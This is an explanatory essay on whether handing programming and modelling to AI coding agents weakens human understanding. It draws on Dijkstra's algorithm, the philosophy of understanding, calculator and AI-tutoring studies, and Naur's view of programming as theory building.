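# Does handing modelling and programming to machines diminish human knowledge, and is knowing a distinctively human good?

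## What understanding is, and two views of handing over the work

People often come to understand something by modelling it, programming it or proving it. A programmer who writes a method for sorting a list learns why the method works, and a mathematician who proves a theorem usually learns more than that it is true. AI systems can now do much of this work from a few sentences of instruction. Programmers, scientists and philosophers disagree about how this affects human understanding. Some expect it to decline without the work that used to produce it, while others think machines take away only the drudgery. They also disagree about whether losing understanding would matter if the machines' results are right.

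In *Grief and the Nonprofessional Programmer*, an essay for the technology publisher O'Reilly, Mike Loukides (2026) described going through a textbook of algorithms and asking Claude Code, a programming tool made by the AI company Anthropic, to animate several that he had not seen in motion before. The last was Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds the shortest route through a network. A few of the animations went wrong until he had the tool write a plan first. He enjoyed himself, but then noticed that he did not really understand Dijkstra's algorithm. He knew what it did and had a vague idea of how, but he had never worked through it closely enough to write the code, and this bothered him.

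Claude Code is a coding agent, an AI system that writes, runs, tests and revises code with little human intervention. In *What is agentic engineering?*, the programmer Simon Willison describes a loop in which the software sends a language model a person's request and a list of tools, runs whichever tools the model calls, and feeds the results back until the model reaches the goal. One of those tools executes code, so the agent could try out what it had written while Loukides attended meetings.

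### Knowing that it works and understanding why

Dijkstra's algorithm finds the shortest routes from one town to all the others. Suppose the road from town A to town B is 4 km long, from A to C 1 km, from C to B 2 km, and from B to D 5 km. Starting from A, the algorithm gives A the distance 0 and every other town the distance infinity, since it has found no route to them yet. It then repeatedly takes the nearest unsettled town, checks whether going through it shortens the route to any unsettled neighbour, and marks the town as settled, which means its distance is final. The first step settles A and sets B's distance to 4 and C's to 1. C is now nearest, and the route to B through C is 1 + 2 = 3, which replaces 4. B is next, and the route through it gives D a distance of 3 + 5 = 8.

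Loukides knew from a textbook that this procedure finds shortest routes. This is knowledge by testimony, which means knowing that something is true because a reliable source said so, without grasping why. Most of what anyone knows is of this sort, and it is not second-rate. For example, a passenger who hears from a guard that the next train arrives at 4:15 knows when it arrives.

Understanding is a grasp of why something is so, and being told the reason does not always provide that grasp. *Testifying Understanding* (Boyd, 2017) discusses a case imagined by the philosopher Duncan Pritchard, in which faulty wiring burns down a family's house. The young son asks his father why it burned down, and the father tells him. The boy can now repeat the true cause, but he has no conception of how wiring could start a fire. The philosopher Alison Hills concludes from cases like this that understanding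 requires what she calls cognitive control, a view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) presents alongside its rivals. On her account, a person who understands can, for example, explain the link between a fact and its reason in their own words, or draw the right conclusion in a similar case.

Three tests follow from this, and Dijkstra's algorithm can serve for all of them.

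The simplest test of understanding is to ask for an explanation, such as why the algorithm can settle the nearest unsettled town and never revisit it. The reason is that any route to that town not yet considered would first have to pass through another unsettled town, which is at least as far away, and the rest of the route cannot have negative length.

A new what-if question requires more. Suppose the numbers stand for the charge that an electric car uses, and the car gains charge on a steep descent. Driving from A to B uses 2 units, A to C uses 3, and the descent from C to B gives 2 back, so it counts as −2. The algorithm settles B at 2 and misses the detour through C, which uses only 1. Anyone who has grasped the explanation will expect this failure, because the explanation assumed that no road has a negative length. But textbooks also warn about negative lengths, so a person could know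 this answer by testimony. The question has to be new to the person who answers it. Fewer people have met the question of whether adding 2 to every road's number, so that none is negative, would rescue the method. It would not, because the detour has two roads and so gets the addition twice. The direct route rises from 2 to 4 and the detour from 1 to 5, so the algorithm would choose the direct route even though it uses more charge.

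The remaining test is to find an error. A faulty version of the program might settle a town as soon as it finds any route there, without waiting until the town is the nearest one left. On the map of four towns, it would give 4 km to B instead of 3, and 9 km to D instead of 8. On many other maps its answers would be correct, and its animation would run as smoothly as that of a sound program. In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026), Hoda Heidari and Aydin Mohseni, who work on machine learning and on philosophy at Carnegie Mellon University, treat a related ability as a distinct part of understanding. They call it critical assessment, the ability to challenge a claim and, when necessary, reject it.

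Tests are needed because feeling that you understand something is a poor guide to whether you do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of bicycles, where people often think they know how moving the pedals drives the bicycle forward but are wrong. Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026), in *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, add that giving a correct answer, being confident and finding an explanation clear are not sufficient evidence either. According to *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026), people have the concept of understanding because they constantly need to decide whom to trust and whom to learn from, and it picks out those whose competence is robust. This is a practical reason to test people on new cases, since someone who has only memorised the answers will do well until the circumstances change.

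Philosophers dispute whether understanding is a separate state or a richer kind of knowledge. The argument about machines depends little on the answer. If understanding why Dijkstra's algorithm works means knowing many connected things about it, Loukides didn't know enough of them.

### The two views as arguments

Handing a program to a coding agent is a case of cognitive offloading, the use of an outside aid to reduce the thinking a task takes. A shopping list does this for memory and a satnav does it for finding the way. Not all offloading is regrettable. The literary scholar Matti Kangaskoski (2023), in *Automation and Loss of Knowledge*, writes that his washing machine has left him with no know-how about detergents, temperatures and soaking times, and that he is content to spend the time learning other things. But he argues that knowledge can be lost and cannot be automated, and he worries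 about automating tasks whose whole purpose is to improve understanding, such as education and research.

The loss view extends that worry to modelling and programming. Its starting point appears in a blog post by the programmer Marty Lamb, Martian Software's *AI-Written Code Is Still Your Code. Are You OK With That?* (2026). Programmers never had to treat understanding their own code as a separate cost, Lamb argues, because writing it "largely *forced* us to understand it." As an argument, the loss view runs as follows:

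1. Making a model, a program or a proof forces the maker to work out why it works.
2. A person who hands the making to a machine skips that working out.
3. Reading the result, checking it or being taught about it does not form understanding as well as making it does.
4. Therefore a person who hands over the making ends up understanding less.

The relief view starts from a division of the work. The programmer Obie Fernandez, in a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, says that agents "take care of the mechanical expression" and leave him with judgment, tradeoffs and intent. Typing code himself now feels to him like a waste of time. Spelled out, the argument is this:

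1. Making a program, a model or a proof consists partly of judgment, such as deciding what it should do, and partly of tedious execution.
2. Machines take over the execution and leave the judgment to people.
3. Whatever understanding people used to gain from the execution, they can gain as well by reading, checking or being taught.
4. Therefore handing over the execution leaves understanding intact, and the time saved can improve it.

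Supporters of the relief view and the loss view can agree that writing code used to force people to understand it, and that much of programming is tedious. They disagree about whether people can come to understand something as well by reading, checking or being taught as by making it. If so, Loukides skipped only one way to understand Dijkstra's algorithm and still had several others, including the textbook in front of him. If not, the textbook would have been a poor substitute for writing the program.

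Losing the pleasure of programming is different from losing understanding, though programmers often mourn both at once. Loukides was replying to Orchard's *Grief and the AI Split* (2026), which distinguishes programmers who love the craft from those who, like Orchard, want the result. Loukides sees himself in both camps, but he says that coding has always frustrated him somewhat, and his worry was about losing understanding.

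Loukides also responds to the precedent that people most often cite for the relief view. In the 1950s programmers began to move from assembly language, which spells out a processor's individual instructions, to languages such as Fortran, and few people now think that signal processing suffered. He replies that nobody could learn signal processing by writing assembly, because programmers had to know what to do before they started, whereas the newer languages let them develop their understanding as they wrote. Giving up Python might therefore remove work that teaches much more about the subject than assembly did. This is one man's impression, and assembly surely taught its users something about processors. But it suggests asking what people learned from doing a piece of work before calling it mechanical.

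Other programmers' reports point the other way. In *Interactive explanations*, Willison describes having an agent write a program that draws word clouds. The agent reported that the program used "Archimedean spiral placement with per-word random angular offset", which did not help him much. A guided walk through the code showed him its structure but gave him no feel for the placement. He then asked for an animation, and from it he understood that the program tries a box for each word, checks whether the box overlaps a word already there, and moves outward along a spiral until it finds room. Willison could explain the method afterwards, which is one of the three tests, though he does not describe trying himself on a what-if question or a planted error. Loukides had also watched an animation made by a machine, but Willison had asked for his in order to find out how something worked.

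Geoffrey Litt, a design engineer at the software company Notion, goes further in the same direction. In *Understanding is the new bottleneck*, Litt (2026) recounts moving his website to an unfamiliar framework. An agent wrote a script that did the job, but when he reviewed it, he could say only that it looked about right. So he had the agent build a sort of game in which he carried out the move himself, step by step, with the old and new sites side by side. He reports gaining "a similar understanding to doing it by hand", much faster, though this is his own estimate and he did not do the job by hand to compare. He still agrees with part of the loss view, since he insists that he comes to understand by doing the steps himself, but he no longer believes that those steps must consist of writing code.

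People may also learn different things by reading than by writing. In *Legitimate Peripheral Participation*, the programmer Kent Beck found that working with an AI taught him to read new programming languages, judge whether the AI was using them well and restructure its code, but not to write much in them unaided. *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English*, an article in The Decoder, reports that Karpathy has noticed his ability to write code by hand fading and that he regards writing and reviewing as different abilities. That loss is real, but someone who can no longer write code by hand may still be able to explain a program, predict its behaviour and find its faults.

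Philosophers have a similar dispute. Linda Zagzebski holds that a person's own mind has to do the work of understanding, so a teacher can at best recreate the conditions for it. Boyd replies that some understanding is easy, and that what is easy depends on what the listener already knows. Someone who knows baseball can understand a pitcher's odd decision from one sentence of explanation. If the same holds for programming, the disputed premise is true of some people and false of others. Fernandez says that judgment is his core value "for someone at my experience level", and an experienced programmer may well understand from a short explanation what a beginner could understand only by writing the program. But the experienced programmer probably acquired the necessary background by writing programs.

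People do not always make the effort to understand, even when they can. Loukides could have read the chapter on Dijkstra's algorithm, but says he was too lazy. Lamb similarly complains that understanding becomes optional once agents do the writing. Litt makes it compulsory for himself by having his agent quiz him with five questions on each change, and he does not send code to others until he passes. The relief view can therefore be right that reading and checking would give people as much understanding as doing the work themselves, while those who hand over the work still understand less because they neither read nor check.

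### Three questions that the debate runs together

Both arguments above address a question about the individual, which is whether a person who delegates work understands less. Loukides didn't already understand Dijkstra's algorithm, and he missed the understanding he would have gained by writing the program himself. An experiment on programmers could help to settle the question.

Loukides's afternoon did not reduce what humanity as a whole understands, since the people who wrote the textbook and many programmers still understand the algorithm. Heidari and Mohseni stress that few physicists can derive the results on which their instruments rely, and that this is tolerable so long as someone in the community understands those results and others can question that person. For Zhu and colleagues, a group understands something when its members have complementary understanding, can find and combine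 it, and can renew it as people come and go. An archive of correct answers does not meet that standard. Individual gaps can still add up to a collective one, because if every new programmer did as Loukides did, the people who understand the algorithm would eventually retire without successors.

Mathematics offers a different kind of case, in which human knowledge grows and human understanding does not keep up. A proof assistant, such as Lean, is a program that accepts a proof written in a formal language only if each step follows by fixed rules from what came before. People still have to make sure that the formal statement matches what they meant. When an AI system writes a proof and Lean accepts it, everyone can know that the theorem is true even if no one has grasped why. Nobody's understanding has fallen, because nobody understood why the theorem was true before.

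A fall in understanding might be bad in itself or only for its effects. Loukides says that he will never need to understand Dijkstra's algorithm. If only effects count, his ignorance did him no harm, and he could put the algorithm in the same category as Kangaskoski's detergents. He also fears that people who leave the understanding of old problems to AI will be unable to solve new ones, but not understanding Dijkstra's algorithm already bothered him before he raised that larger concern.

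## Writing, calculating machines and pocket calculators

Supporters of the relief view can point out that people handed memory to writing and arithmetic to machines, despite critics' warnings that minds would suffer, and that hardly anyone would now give up either aid. How far this history supports handing over more depends on what the critics feared and on what people kept doing for themselves.

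The oldest famous warning comes from Plato's *Phaedrus*, a dialogue of the fourth century BC. Socrates tells a story about the Egyptian god Theuth, who offers King Thamus the art of writing as an aid to memory and wisdom. Thamus expects the opposite. He says that people who can look things up will stop exercising their memory, and that those who read widely without a teacher will seem wise while remaining ignorant.

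Socrates then objects that a reader who questions a book only gets the same words back. The book cannot adapt to different readers, and its author has to defend it against unfair attacks. At best, he thinks, it reminds people of what they already know. He prefers the knowledge that a teacher gives a suitable pupil through discussion, because the pupil can defend it and pass it on to others. He says that someone with such knowledge would not entrust it to ink, just as a sensible farmer would not sow his real crop in the pots where Athenians forced plants to flower in eight days for a festival.

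So his complaint is about readers' understanding, not about how much books contain. A reader can take a true sentence from a book and know it by testimony, but still be unable to explain it or answer a new question about it.

Defenders of the relief view have a good reply to Socrates. He was probably right that people who can write memorise less, but writing gave them access to far more than anyone could memorise, including his own argument, which survives because Plato wrote it down. Readers also still had teachers and argued with each other, so books added to discussion more than they replaced it. Chatbots avoid part of his complaint about writing, since they answer questions and adjust their explanations to the person asking. But Socrates also wanted pupils to be able to defend what they know, and someone who gets an excellent defence from a chatbot may still be unable to give one themselves.

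### Hours lost to calculation

In the early 1670s the philosopher and mathematician Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz designed a calculating machine that could multiply and divide. It did not work very well, according to MathPages' *The Most Teachable of Mortals*, but it impressed the Royal Society in London enough to win him election in 1673. In a manuscript of 1685 he wrote that the machine would help astronomers, because the amount of calculating they had to do discouraged them from correcting their tables, working on hypotheses and discussing their observations. He thought it unworthy of excellent men "to lose hours like slaves in the labour of calculation", in the translation quoted by the blog (Roughly) Daily, when anyone could safely do the work with a machine.

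If Leibniz was right, long multiplication taught astronomers nothing about the planets and took time they could have spent learning something. But he was writing about people who already knew how to multiply, and a working machine multiplies correctly whoever turns the handle. That is why they could "safely" leave the work to someone else.

The British mathematician and philosopher Alfred North Whitehead generalized the point in *An Introduction to Mathematics* (1911). In a passage that Today in Science History reproduces, he argued that civilization advances as people become able to do a growing number of important things "without thinking about them", and he rejected the advice that people should always think about what they are doing. He compared acts of thought to cavalry charges, which need fresh horses and should be saved for decisive moments.

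Whitehead was discussing mathematical symbols. Anyone who has learned algebra solves 3x + 7 = 22 by subtracting 7 from both sides and dividing by 3, without thinking about why these steps work. That leaves attention free for harder questions, such as whether the equation describes the problem. *A review of Alfred North Whitehead’s “Introduction to Mathematics”* (2024) reads the remark as foretelling automation, and the argument about scarce attention does apply to machines. But Whitehead meant operations that people perform themselves. People who solve equations by habit can usually work out why a step is valid because they once learned it, while those who have always had a machine solve them may never have learned it.

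### Calculators in the classroom

Pocket calculators let researchers test the relief view by comparing classes that used them with classes that did not. In 1986 Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart published a meta-analysis, or statistical summary, of 79 research reports. Meta-analyses like theirs report effect sizes, which measure the gap between two groups in standard deviations so that scores from different tests can be compared. Researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small.

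About half of the studies found no significant difference in achievement, but together they showed that average pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary lessons became slightly better at pencil-and-paper mathematics, by about 0.14. The exception was Grade 4, where nine- and ten-year-olds who used calculators over a sustained period did worse at basic skills, by about 0.15. American pupils of that age are usually still learning to multiply and divide large numbers by hand, so the calculator may have replaced practice they needed, though the meta-analysis could not establish this.

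Aimee Ellington's 2003 meta-analysis of 54 studies separated tests that allowed calculators from tests that did not. On tests without calculators, pupils who had used them in lessons scored a little under 0.2 standard deviations higher than other pupils in operational skills, and about the same in computation and grasp of concepts. On tests with calculators, they were ahead by roughly 0.3 to 0.4, but those scores partly reflect what the calculator did. The tests without calculators are better evidence of what pupils had learned, and they show a small benefit and no harm. Pupils gained most when teachers used calculators to teach, and not just for drill or checking answers. Ellington also called for more research on whether the skills lasted.

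Jeremy Hodgen and colleagues gave similar advice in a 2018 review for the Education Endowment Foundation, an English charity. They recommend, in a passage quoted in Research School Network's *From soundbite to sound practice*, that primary pupils should not use calculators every day and that secondary pupils should have freer access. They add that when teachers combine calculators with mental methods, pupils get better at arithmetic in general and tend to use calculators less but more sensibly.

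### A machine that answers the whole question

A calculator can divide 13 by 3, but it cannot find the line through the point (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. The pupil has to know that parallel lines have the same slope, work out that the slope is 2/3, and use the point to find the rest of the equation. A language model can do all of this from the wording of the exercise.

This exercise comes from a field experiment by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, described in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* and published in the journal PNAS in 2025. Nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school took part in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic the class had already covered, the students worked on practice problems, and then they sat an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems.

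The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three conditions for the practice period. Some students had only their textbook and notes. Others also had GPT Base, a chat program running on OpenAI's GPT-4 that would give the solution if asked. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but was instructed to give hints and not the full answer. Teachers had supplied it with the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes. For the parallel line problem, it would start by asking what the student knew about the slopes of parallel lines.

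The table gives average scores out of 100. Each GPT group's score is the score of the group without AI plus the estimated effect of the program.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes only | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 (48% higher) | 26.7 (17% lower) |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 (127% higher) | 31.7 (no significant difference) |

Students with GPT Base did better than students without AI while they had help, and worse once they lost it. Yet they thought they had done no worse and learned no less. Students with GPT Tutor believed they had done better in the exam, but they had not.

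Bastani and colleagues conclude that students mostly copied GPT Base's answers. The chat records fit this, because the students' most common message was a request for the answer. Students also had a reason to copy, as practice scores counted towards their grades. GPT Base's arithmetic errors lowered practice scores about as much as its logical errors did, although students who were following the working should have caught the arithmetic errors more easily. GPT Base was right only 51% of the time when the researchers repeatedly asked it for the answers to the practice problems, so it might have done harm by teaching wrong methods. But its logical errors on a practice problem lowered scores on that problem with no detectable further effect on the matching exam problem.

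GPT-4 is now an old model, and current ones rarely get exercises like these wrong. More accurate answers would raise practice scores, but if copying did the harm, they would not help students in the exam and might even make copying more tempting. Unlike the other program, GPT Tutor withheld answers and had the correct solutions in its instructions, so the experiment does not show how much each difference contributed to the results.

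Later research suggests that the effect of AI on learning depends on what students use it for. In November 2026 Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University updated a review of AI in education. Their collection held 1,686 papers, and across the two editions of the review they found 52 with strong evidence of cause and effect. Schwartz (2026), in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?*, reported for Education Week that some uses looked more promising than others, but almost all came with caveats. Such strict selection seems wise, given the audit that Barshay (2026) describes in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*. It found serious flaws in the meta-analyses of AI in education, all of which had reported a benefit.

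Walker and colleagues distinguish students who have AI produce their work from students who use it to help them learn. The first use is riskier. For example, after ChatGPT was released, students on one online mathematics platform began to spend less time on practice problems that they could easily paste into a chatbot than on problems that involved graphs. In supervised tests, the same students did relatively worse on the kind of problem that was easy to paste.

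The second use sometimes helps. In an experiment by Contractor and Reyes, 211 American undergraduates studied an unfamiliar technical topic and wrote an essay about it, using either AI or traditional resources. Those with AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on an unaided knowledge test, and the advantage lasted at least a week. Students who mainly had the AI draft their essays wrote better ones while they had it, but lost that gain when they wrote alone. Students chose how to use the AI, so other differences between them could explain this last result.

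The evidence is mixed on whether a good tutor withholds the answer. Cao and colleagues found that college students learned more when a chatbot gave them the answer with an explanation straight away than when it first offered encouragement and hints. In another American study, students who had to attempt a task before they could use AI learned no more than those who did not have to. What students had to do afterwards may matter more. Middle-school pupils who practised mathematics with an AI tutor gained significantly on the practised material only if the software made them answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on.

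These results give some support to the relief view's claim that people can learn as well from explanations as from doing all the work. They don't settle it, because most of the new studies involve university students rather than schoolchildren, and none of the 52 shows whether gains last more than a short time.

### When handing over is harmless

Tedious work can teach people a great deal or very little, and *In Defense of Drudgery* (2025), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, gives examples of both. Its author learned engineering drawing with a pencil and a gum eraser, and thinks that computer-aided design made this skill obsolete "for the better". But he or she also argues that people who search the literature themselves come across ideas they weren't looking for and learn to notice when sources disagree, and that the best programmers became good through routine coding.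 The commentary includes no measurements and no rule for telling which tedious work is instructive.

The calculator suggests a rule. No study isolated what made calculators fairly harmless, but three conditions fit the findings.

A calculator carries out a well-defined operation with one right answer and leaves the pupil to decide which operation the problem needs. Suppose 130 pupils are going on a trip in buses with 40 seats. After the pupil has chosen division, the calculator gives 3.25 for 130 ÷ 40, and the pupil still has to see that the school needs four buses. Drawing a line that an engineer has already specified is similarly well defined. Searching the literature is different because researchers often find out what is relevant only as they read.

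The setback in Grade 4 and the advice to limit calculators in primary school both support the condition that the pupil learn the operation first. The condition needs qualifying, though, because few adults ever learned to work out square roots by hand, and the square-root key does them no obvious harm. Knowing what a square root is seems to be enough for them.

A pupil can check a calculator's answer. Since 48 × 52 must be close to 50 × 50, or 2,500, a display of 24,960 means that someone pressed a wrong key. A pupil who knows what a square root is can check one by squaring it.

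An AI system that also chooses the method makes all three conditions harder to meet. The exercise about the parallel line is still well defined, because it has one correct answer. But the student now hands over more than a single operation, including the step of recognising that slopes matter, which the exercise was meant to teach. Outside school, a request such as "work out how many buses the town needs" has no single right answer until someone decides what to count and what to ignore, and an AI system can make those decisions without the user noticing.

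Users differ in whether they learned the method before handing it to a machine. An engineer who has found hundreds of parallel lines loses little by having a machine find the next one. The Turkish students had met their topics in earlier lessons and had just watched a teacher solve examples, yet those without AI scored only 28 out of 100 on the practice problems. They had not mastered the method from the lessons, and practice was their chance to do so.

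People can often still check an AI's answer. Anyone can put the point (−2, 3) into the AI's equation, 2x − 3y + 13 = 0, and see that −4 − 9 + 13 makes zero. But that only shows that the line passes through the point. To see that it is also parallel, the student has to know what the equations of parallel lines have in common, which they could avoid learning by copying the answer. Similarly, checking the arithmetic in the bus plan would not reveal that the AI had left out the pupils who use wheelchairs.

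The relief view is therefore strongest for people like Leibniz's astronomers, who have already learned the work and can judge the result. Beginners can reach the same position if they learn to choose methods before they let a machine choose, but someone now has to insist that they do. This was unnecessary with pocket calculators, which could not read the question, so users had to choose the method themselves.

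## A compiler handed to a second team: Naur's argument that programming builds a theory

Because people keep changing a program for as long as they use it, the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur thought the programmers' understanding mattered more than the code. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), he argued that the main purpose of programming is for programmers to build a theory. He used "theory" to mean the knowledge that lets a program's makers explain it, justify it and change it well. If he is right, a team that receives a complete program without its theory will struggle to change it.

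### Two programs and the people who knew them

Naur's main case concerns a compiler, a program that translates the code people write into instructions a computer can run. A team he calls group A had written one for a language, L, and it worked very well. Group B needed a compiler for a slightly larger version of L on a different computer. It decided to start from group A's compiler and signed a contract for support. Group A supplied the full annotated program text, extensive written discussion of the design, and personal advice.

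While designing the extensions, group B sent its proposals to group A for review. In several major cases, the proposals made no use of facilities that the compiler already had and that group A's documentation discussed at length. Instead, they added patches to the compiler that, in Naur's words, "effectively destroyed its power and simplicity". Members of group A saw this instantly and could suggest simple solutions that fitted the existing structure.

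Naur gives no details of the patches, so take a hypothetical example. Suppose group A's compiler turned every kind of loop into the same simple form before translating it. A programmer who had noticed this would add a new kind of loop by writing one short rule that turned it into that form, while one who had missed it might write a separate translator for the new loop. Either version would run correctly, but with the separate translator, anyone who later improved the handling of loops would have to do the work twice.

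With group A's help, group B got the compiler it wanted. Other programmers in the same organisation then took it over without that help. About ten years later, a member of group A learned that the compiler's original structure was still visible, but that additions of many different kinds had made it entirely ineffective.

The second case is a system of about 200,000 lines that monitored industrial production. Its producer adapted each copy to the customer's sensors and displays. The programmers who installed the system and diagnosed its faults had worked on it full time for several years, starting while it was still being designed. They relied almost entirely on their knowledge of the system and the annotated code, and couldn't think of any further documentation that would help them. The programmers who ran the system at particular sites had the documentation and full guidance from the producer's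 staff. They still regularly had problems because they had not properly understood the documentation, and the installation programmers solved these problems easily.

### Why Naur thought documents could not carry a theory

Naur took his notion of a theory from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. People do many things intelligently, such as fishing or telling jokes, without being able to explain how. On Ryle's account, someone who has a theory can also explain what they do, and answer questions and argue about it. Acting intelligently does not always mean following rules. If it did, people would need further rules for following those rules well, and so on without end.

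Ryle also separated building a theory from using one. *Go read Peter Naur's "Programming as Theory Building" and then come back* (Dave, 2025) quotes a passage in which he compares a theory to a path that a farmer made by digging and fetching gravel, and can now stroll along. This seems to favour the loss view, because someone who receives a finished program has not done the work of building its theory. But people also stroll along paths that others made, so the comparison does not settle whether they can use theories that others built.

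A small program shows what Naur expected of a programmer who has its theory. A library uses it to work out fines for late books, in cents:

```
def fine(days_late):
    if days_late <= 3:
        return 0
    return min(20 * days_late, 500)
```

A reader whose book is up to three days late pays nothing. Anyone later than that owes 20 cents for every day since the due date, up to 5 euros.

The programmer can explain how the program relates to the world. For example, the program counts days late until staff scan the book, which may be some time after the reader returned it. The programmer can also justify each part. Staff don't empty the returns box at weekends, so a book due on Friday and put in the box that evening counts as three days late on Monday. The free days are there to protect readers who were on time. Finally, the programmer can respond well to new demands. If the library buys a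 box that scans books immediately, the program will run as before, but the reason for the free days will be gone, and the programmer will know to ask whether readers should keep them.

A one-line comment in the code could record why the free days exist. Naur's claim that documents are never enough therefore has to rest on knowledge that is harder to write down:

1. People will want to change any program that they use.
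2. Programmers can usually make a change in several ways that all work, but some fit the program's design and others are patches that spoil it.
3. To choose well, a programmer has to see how the new demand resembles what the program already does.
4. Nobody can state criteria for such resemblances, just as nobody can for recognising a face, a tune or the taste of a wine.
5. Therefore documents cannot contain everything that a programmer needs to know to change the program well.

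He supports the fourth step with Newton's mechanics. Knowing that force equals mass times acceleration is not enough to have Newton's theory. A physicist must also see that the law applies to pendulums and planets, and recognise other things like them.

Even if Naur is right that a theory cannot be stated as rules, this does not show that it is "inextricably bound to human beings", as he puts it. Nobody can list the criteria for recognising a particular face, but people can learn to recognise a stranger from photographs. Documents might similarly teach through examples what they cannot state as rules, perhaps by showing how the makers handled earlier changes. Computers also now recognise faces and tunes after training on examples, without anyone having written down the criteria.

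Naur thought newcomers should learn a program's theory by working closely with people who already had it, much as they would learn to play an instrument. This supports the loss view's claim that reading teaches less than doing. But for Naur, doing included more than writing code. The people who knew the monitoring system best installed it and traced its faults, and he wanted newcomers to discuss how a program relates to the world around it. People could do much of this with a machine-written program.

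A program dies, in Naur's terms, when the team that has its theory breaks up. It may still produce useful results, and its death shows only when people ask for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. To revive it, a new team would have to rebuild the theory, which he calls "strictly impossible" from documentation alone. He seems to mean that the team could not recover the original theory, since he also says that revival is costly and may produce a different theory that doesn't quite fit the code. He would usually prefer the new team to discard the code and solve the problem afresh. By his definition, a program that no person has ever understood was never alive, even if it runs well.

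### Unwritable or merely unwritten

Naur's two anecdotes can show that good documentation sometimes fails, but not how often or why. He drew them from his own experience or from people directly involved, and he names neither program. Group A was judging proposals to alter its own work. He doesn't compare the two groups' skill or say how long group B had spent with the documents, so group B might just have needed more time with them. The installation programmers had years of practice, so anyone would expect them to do better than the people at each site. The compiler's decay fits his explanation, but ten years of hurried changes might have spoiled it even if the people making them had understood it. In the same essay, Naur criticizes advocates of programming methods for relying on published reports instead of controlled experiments, but his own cases aren't controlled experiments either.

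One detail of the compiler case counts against Naur's conclusion. Group A had already written about the facilities that group B overlooked. Fox (2026), in *Holding A Theory*, infers that group B had the same information as group A, and that its problem was not knowing which parts mattered. Fox objects to placing the theory wholly in programmers' heads, and thinks it is spread across people, organisations, documents, code and running systems. If a compiler has simple ways to add features, its makers ought to be able to write documentation that leads newcomers to them.

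The computer scientist Donald Knuth had a similar hope for literate programming, in which programmers write a program as an essay with the code embedded in it. Burke (2026), in *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents*, revives the idea and advises that the prose give reasons and constraints instead of restating the code. Burke leaves it to future work to test whether this helps.

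Some missing knowledge has certainly just not been written down. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) describes a small test on a program with two interchangeable login modules. The team had approved only one, and nothing in the code showed which. Without a note of the decision, coding agents judged the modules equally suitable, guessed, and repeated the mistake every time. With a note, they never did. But whoever wrote the note knew what the next programmer would need to ask. Group B needed to know where a new feature belonged, and people writing a manual can foresee only some questions of that kind. Socrates had the same complaint about books, which only repeat themselves when a reader questions them. Naur's cases therefore support a practical warning about relying on documents better than they support his claim of impossibility.

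Monperrus (2026), in *Knowledge as Code*, claims the opposite of Naur. Coding agents retain nothing from one session to the next, so a program's theory has to be stored outside them, mainly in the code, where people can inspect it and machines can test it. But Monperrus concedes that a computer cannot execute goals, values or the reasons for a choice. Programmers put these in comments, which no test checks. At the library, a test could confirm that three days cost nothing, and it would still pass after the new returns box arrived.

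### How much detail people can do without

Even if the theory has to exist in people's minds, they may not need all of it. Jennifer Moore argued in a Mastodon summary of her essay *Losing the imitation game* (2023) that people learn to make sense of complex systems by making them, so giving computers the most instructive work is "selling out our futures". Stephen Downes, who writes about learning and technology, replied that this depends on what people need to learn. Programmers moved beyond machine language long ago and now depend on layers of tools and ready-made code.

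Naur's compiler example suggests a limit to this reply. People who wrote programs in language L could rely on group A's compiler without knowing how it worked, but group B needed to know because it had to change the compiler. Programmers can ignore a layer as long as someone else maintains it. A team that has an agent write its program will still want changes to it, so the team must either have the theory itself or be able to trust the agent to have it.

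In *Programming (with AI agents) as theory building*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke thinks that people can keep enough of the theory. He agrees with Naur that the theory is the main product of programming, and he admits that even conscientious programmers build a less detailed one when they use AI. But he argues that every mental model leaves something out. A programmer may understand every line of a system and still know little about the operating system it runs on. Goedecke is content to know what the main components do and how data flows between them, without knowing how each one works.

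He describes running two or three agents at once and rejecting about 80 per cent of their work because it does not fit his model of the system. He reviews the rest carefully and uses about half of it, or roughly a tenth of what the agents produce. Without a theory of the system, he would have little basis for rejecting so much. But this does not show that his judgments are right, or how someone who had never written such systems by hand would learn to make such judgments.

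### Agents that have to start again

Dave argues that agents cannot have theories, because language models train on the output of people's work and do not do the work. Goedecke replies that he can see agents doing the work in their logs, where they form hypotheses about a program, test them and revise them, and that they sometimes find a bug before he does. He doesn't mind whether the result is a "real" theory. Naur's definition favours Goedecke, since it depends on what someone can explain, justify and change.

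By that standard, agents have partial theories. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that researchers could read properties of a program from an agent's internal states, including those of versions the agent had not yet written. But Balepur, Tomlinson and Schnabel (2026), in *Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents*, found a weakness close to group B's. They gave agents two classes, or bundles of related code, and asked them to move the shared logic into one place while preserving every difference. Accuracy fell as the classes grew, although the agents had handled most other large editing tasks almost perfectly. The agents relied too much on names and had trouble with single-line differences. The models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and newer ones may do better.

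Goedecke's larger worry was that agents lose whatever theory they have built when a session ends. *Turning Coding Sessions Into Shared Agent Memory* (Dolezal, 2026) reports that agents at Dosu, a company that sells a remedy, learned the same requirement for building a program in 59 of 107 sessions. Goedecke predicted that the next big advance would let agents keep longer-term theories, perhaps by changing their own weights, the numbers that a model learns in training.

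By late 2026 agents have lasting memory, but it consists largely of documents. According to Anthropic's guide to Claude Code, each session starts afresh, then loads instructions people have written and notes Claude has made. If Naur is right about documents, such notes should be of limited use, and so far they are. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) found that instruction files did not significantly change how often agents succeeded, whether developers or language models wrote them.

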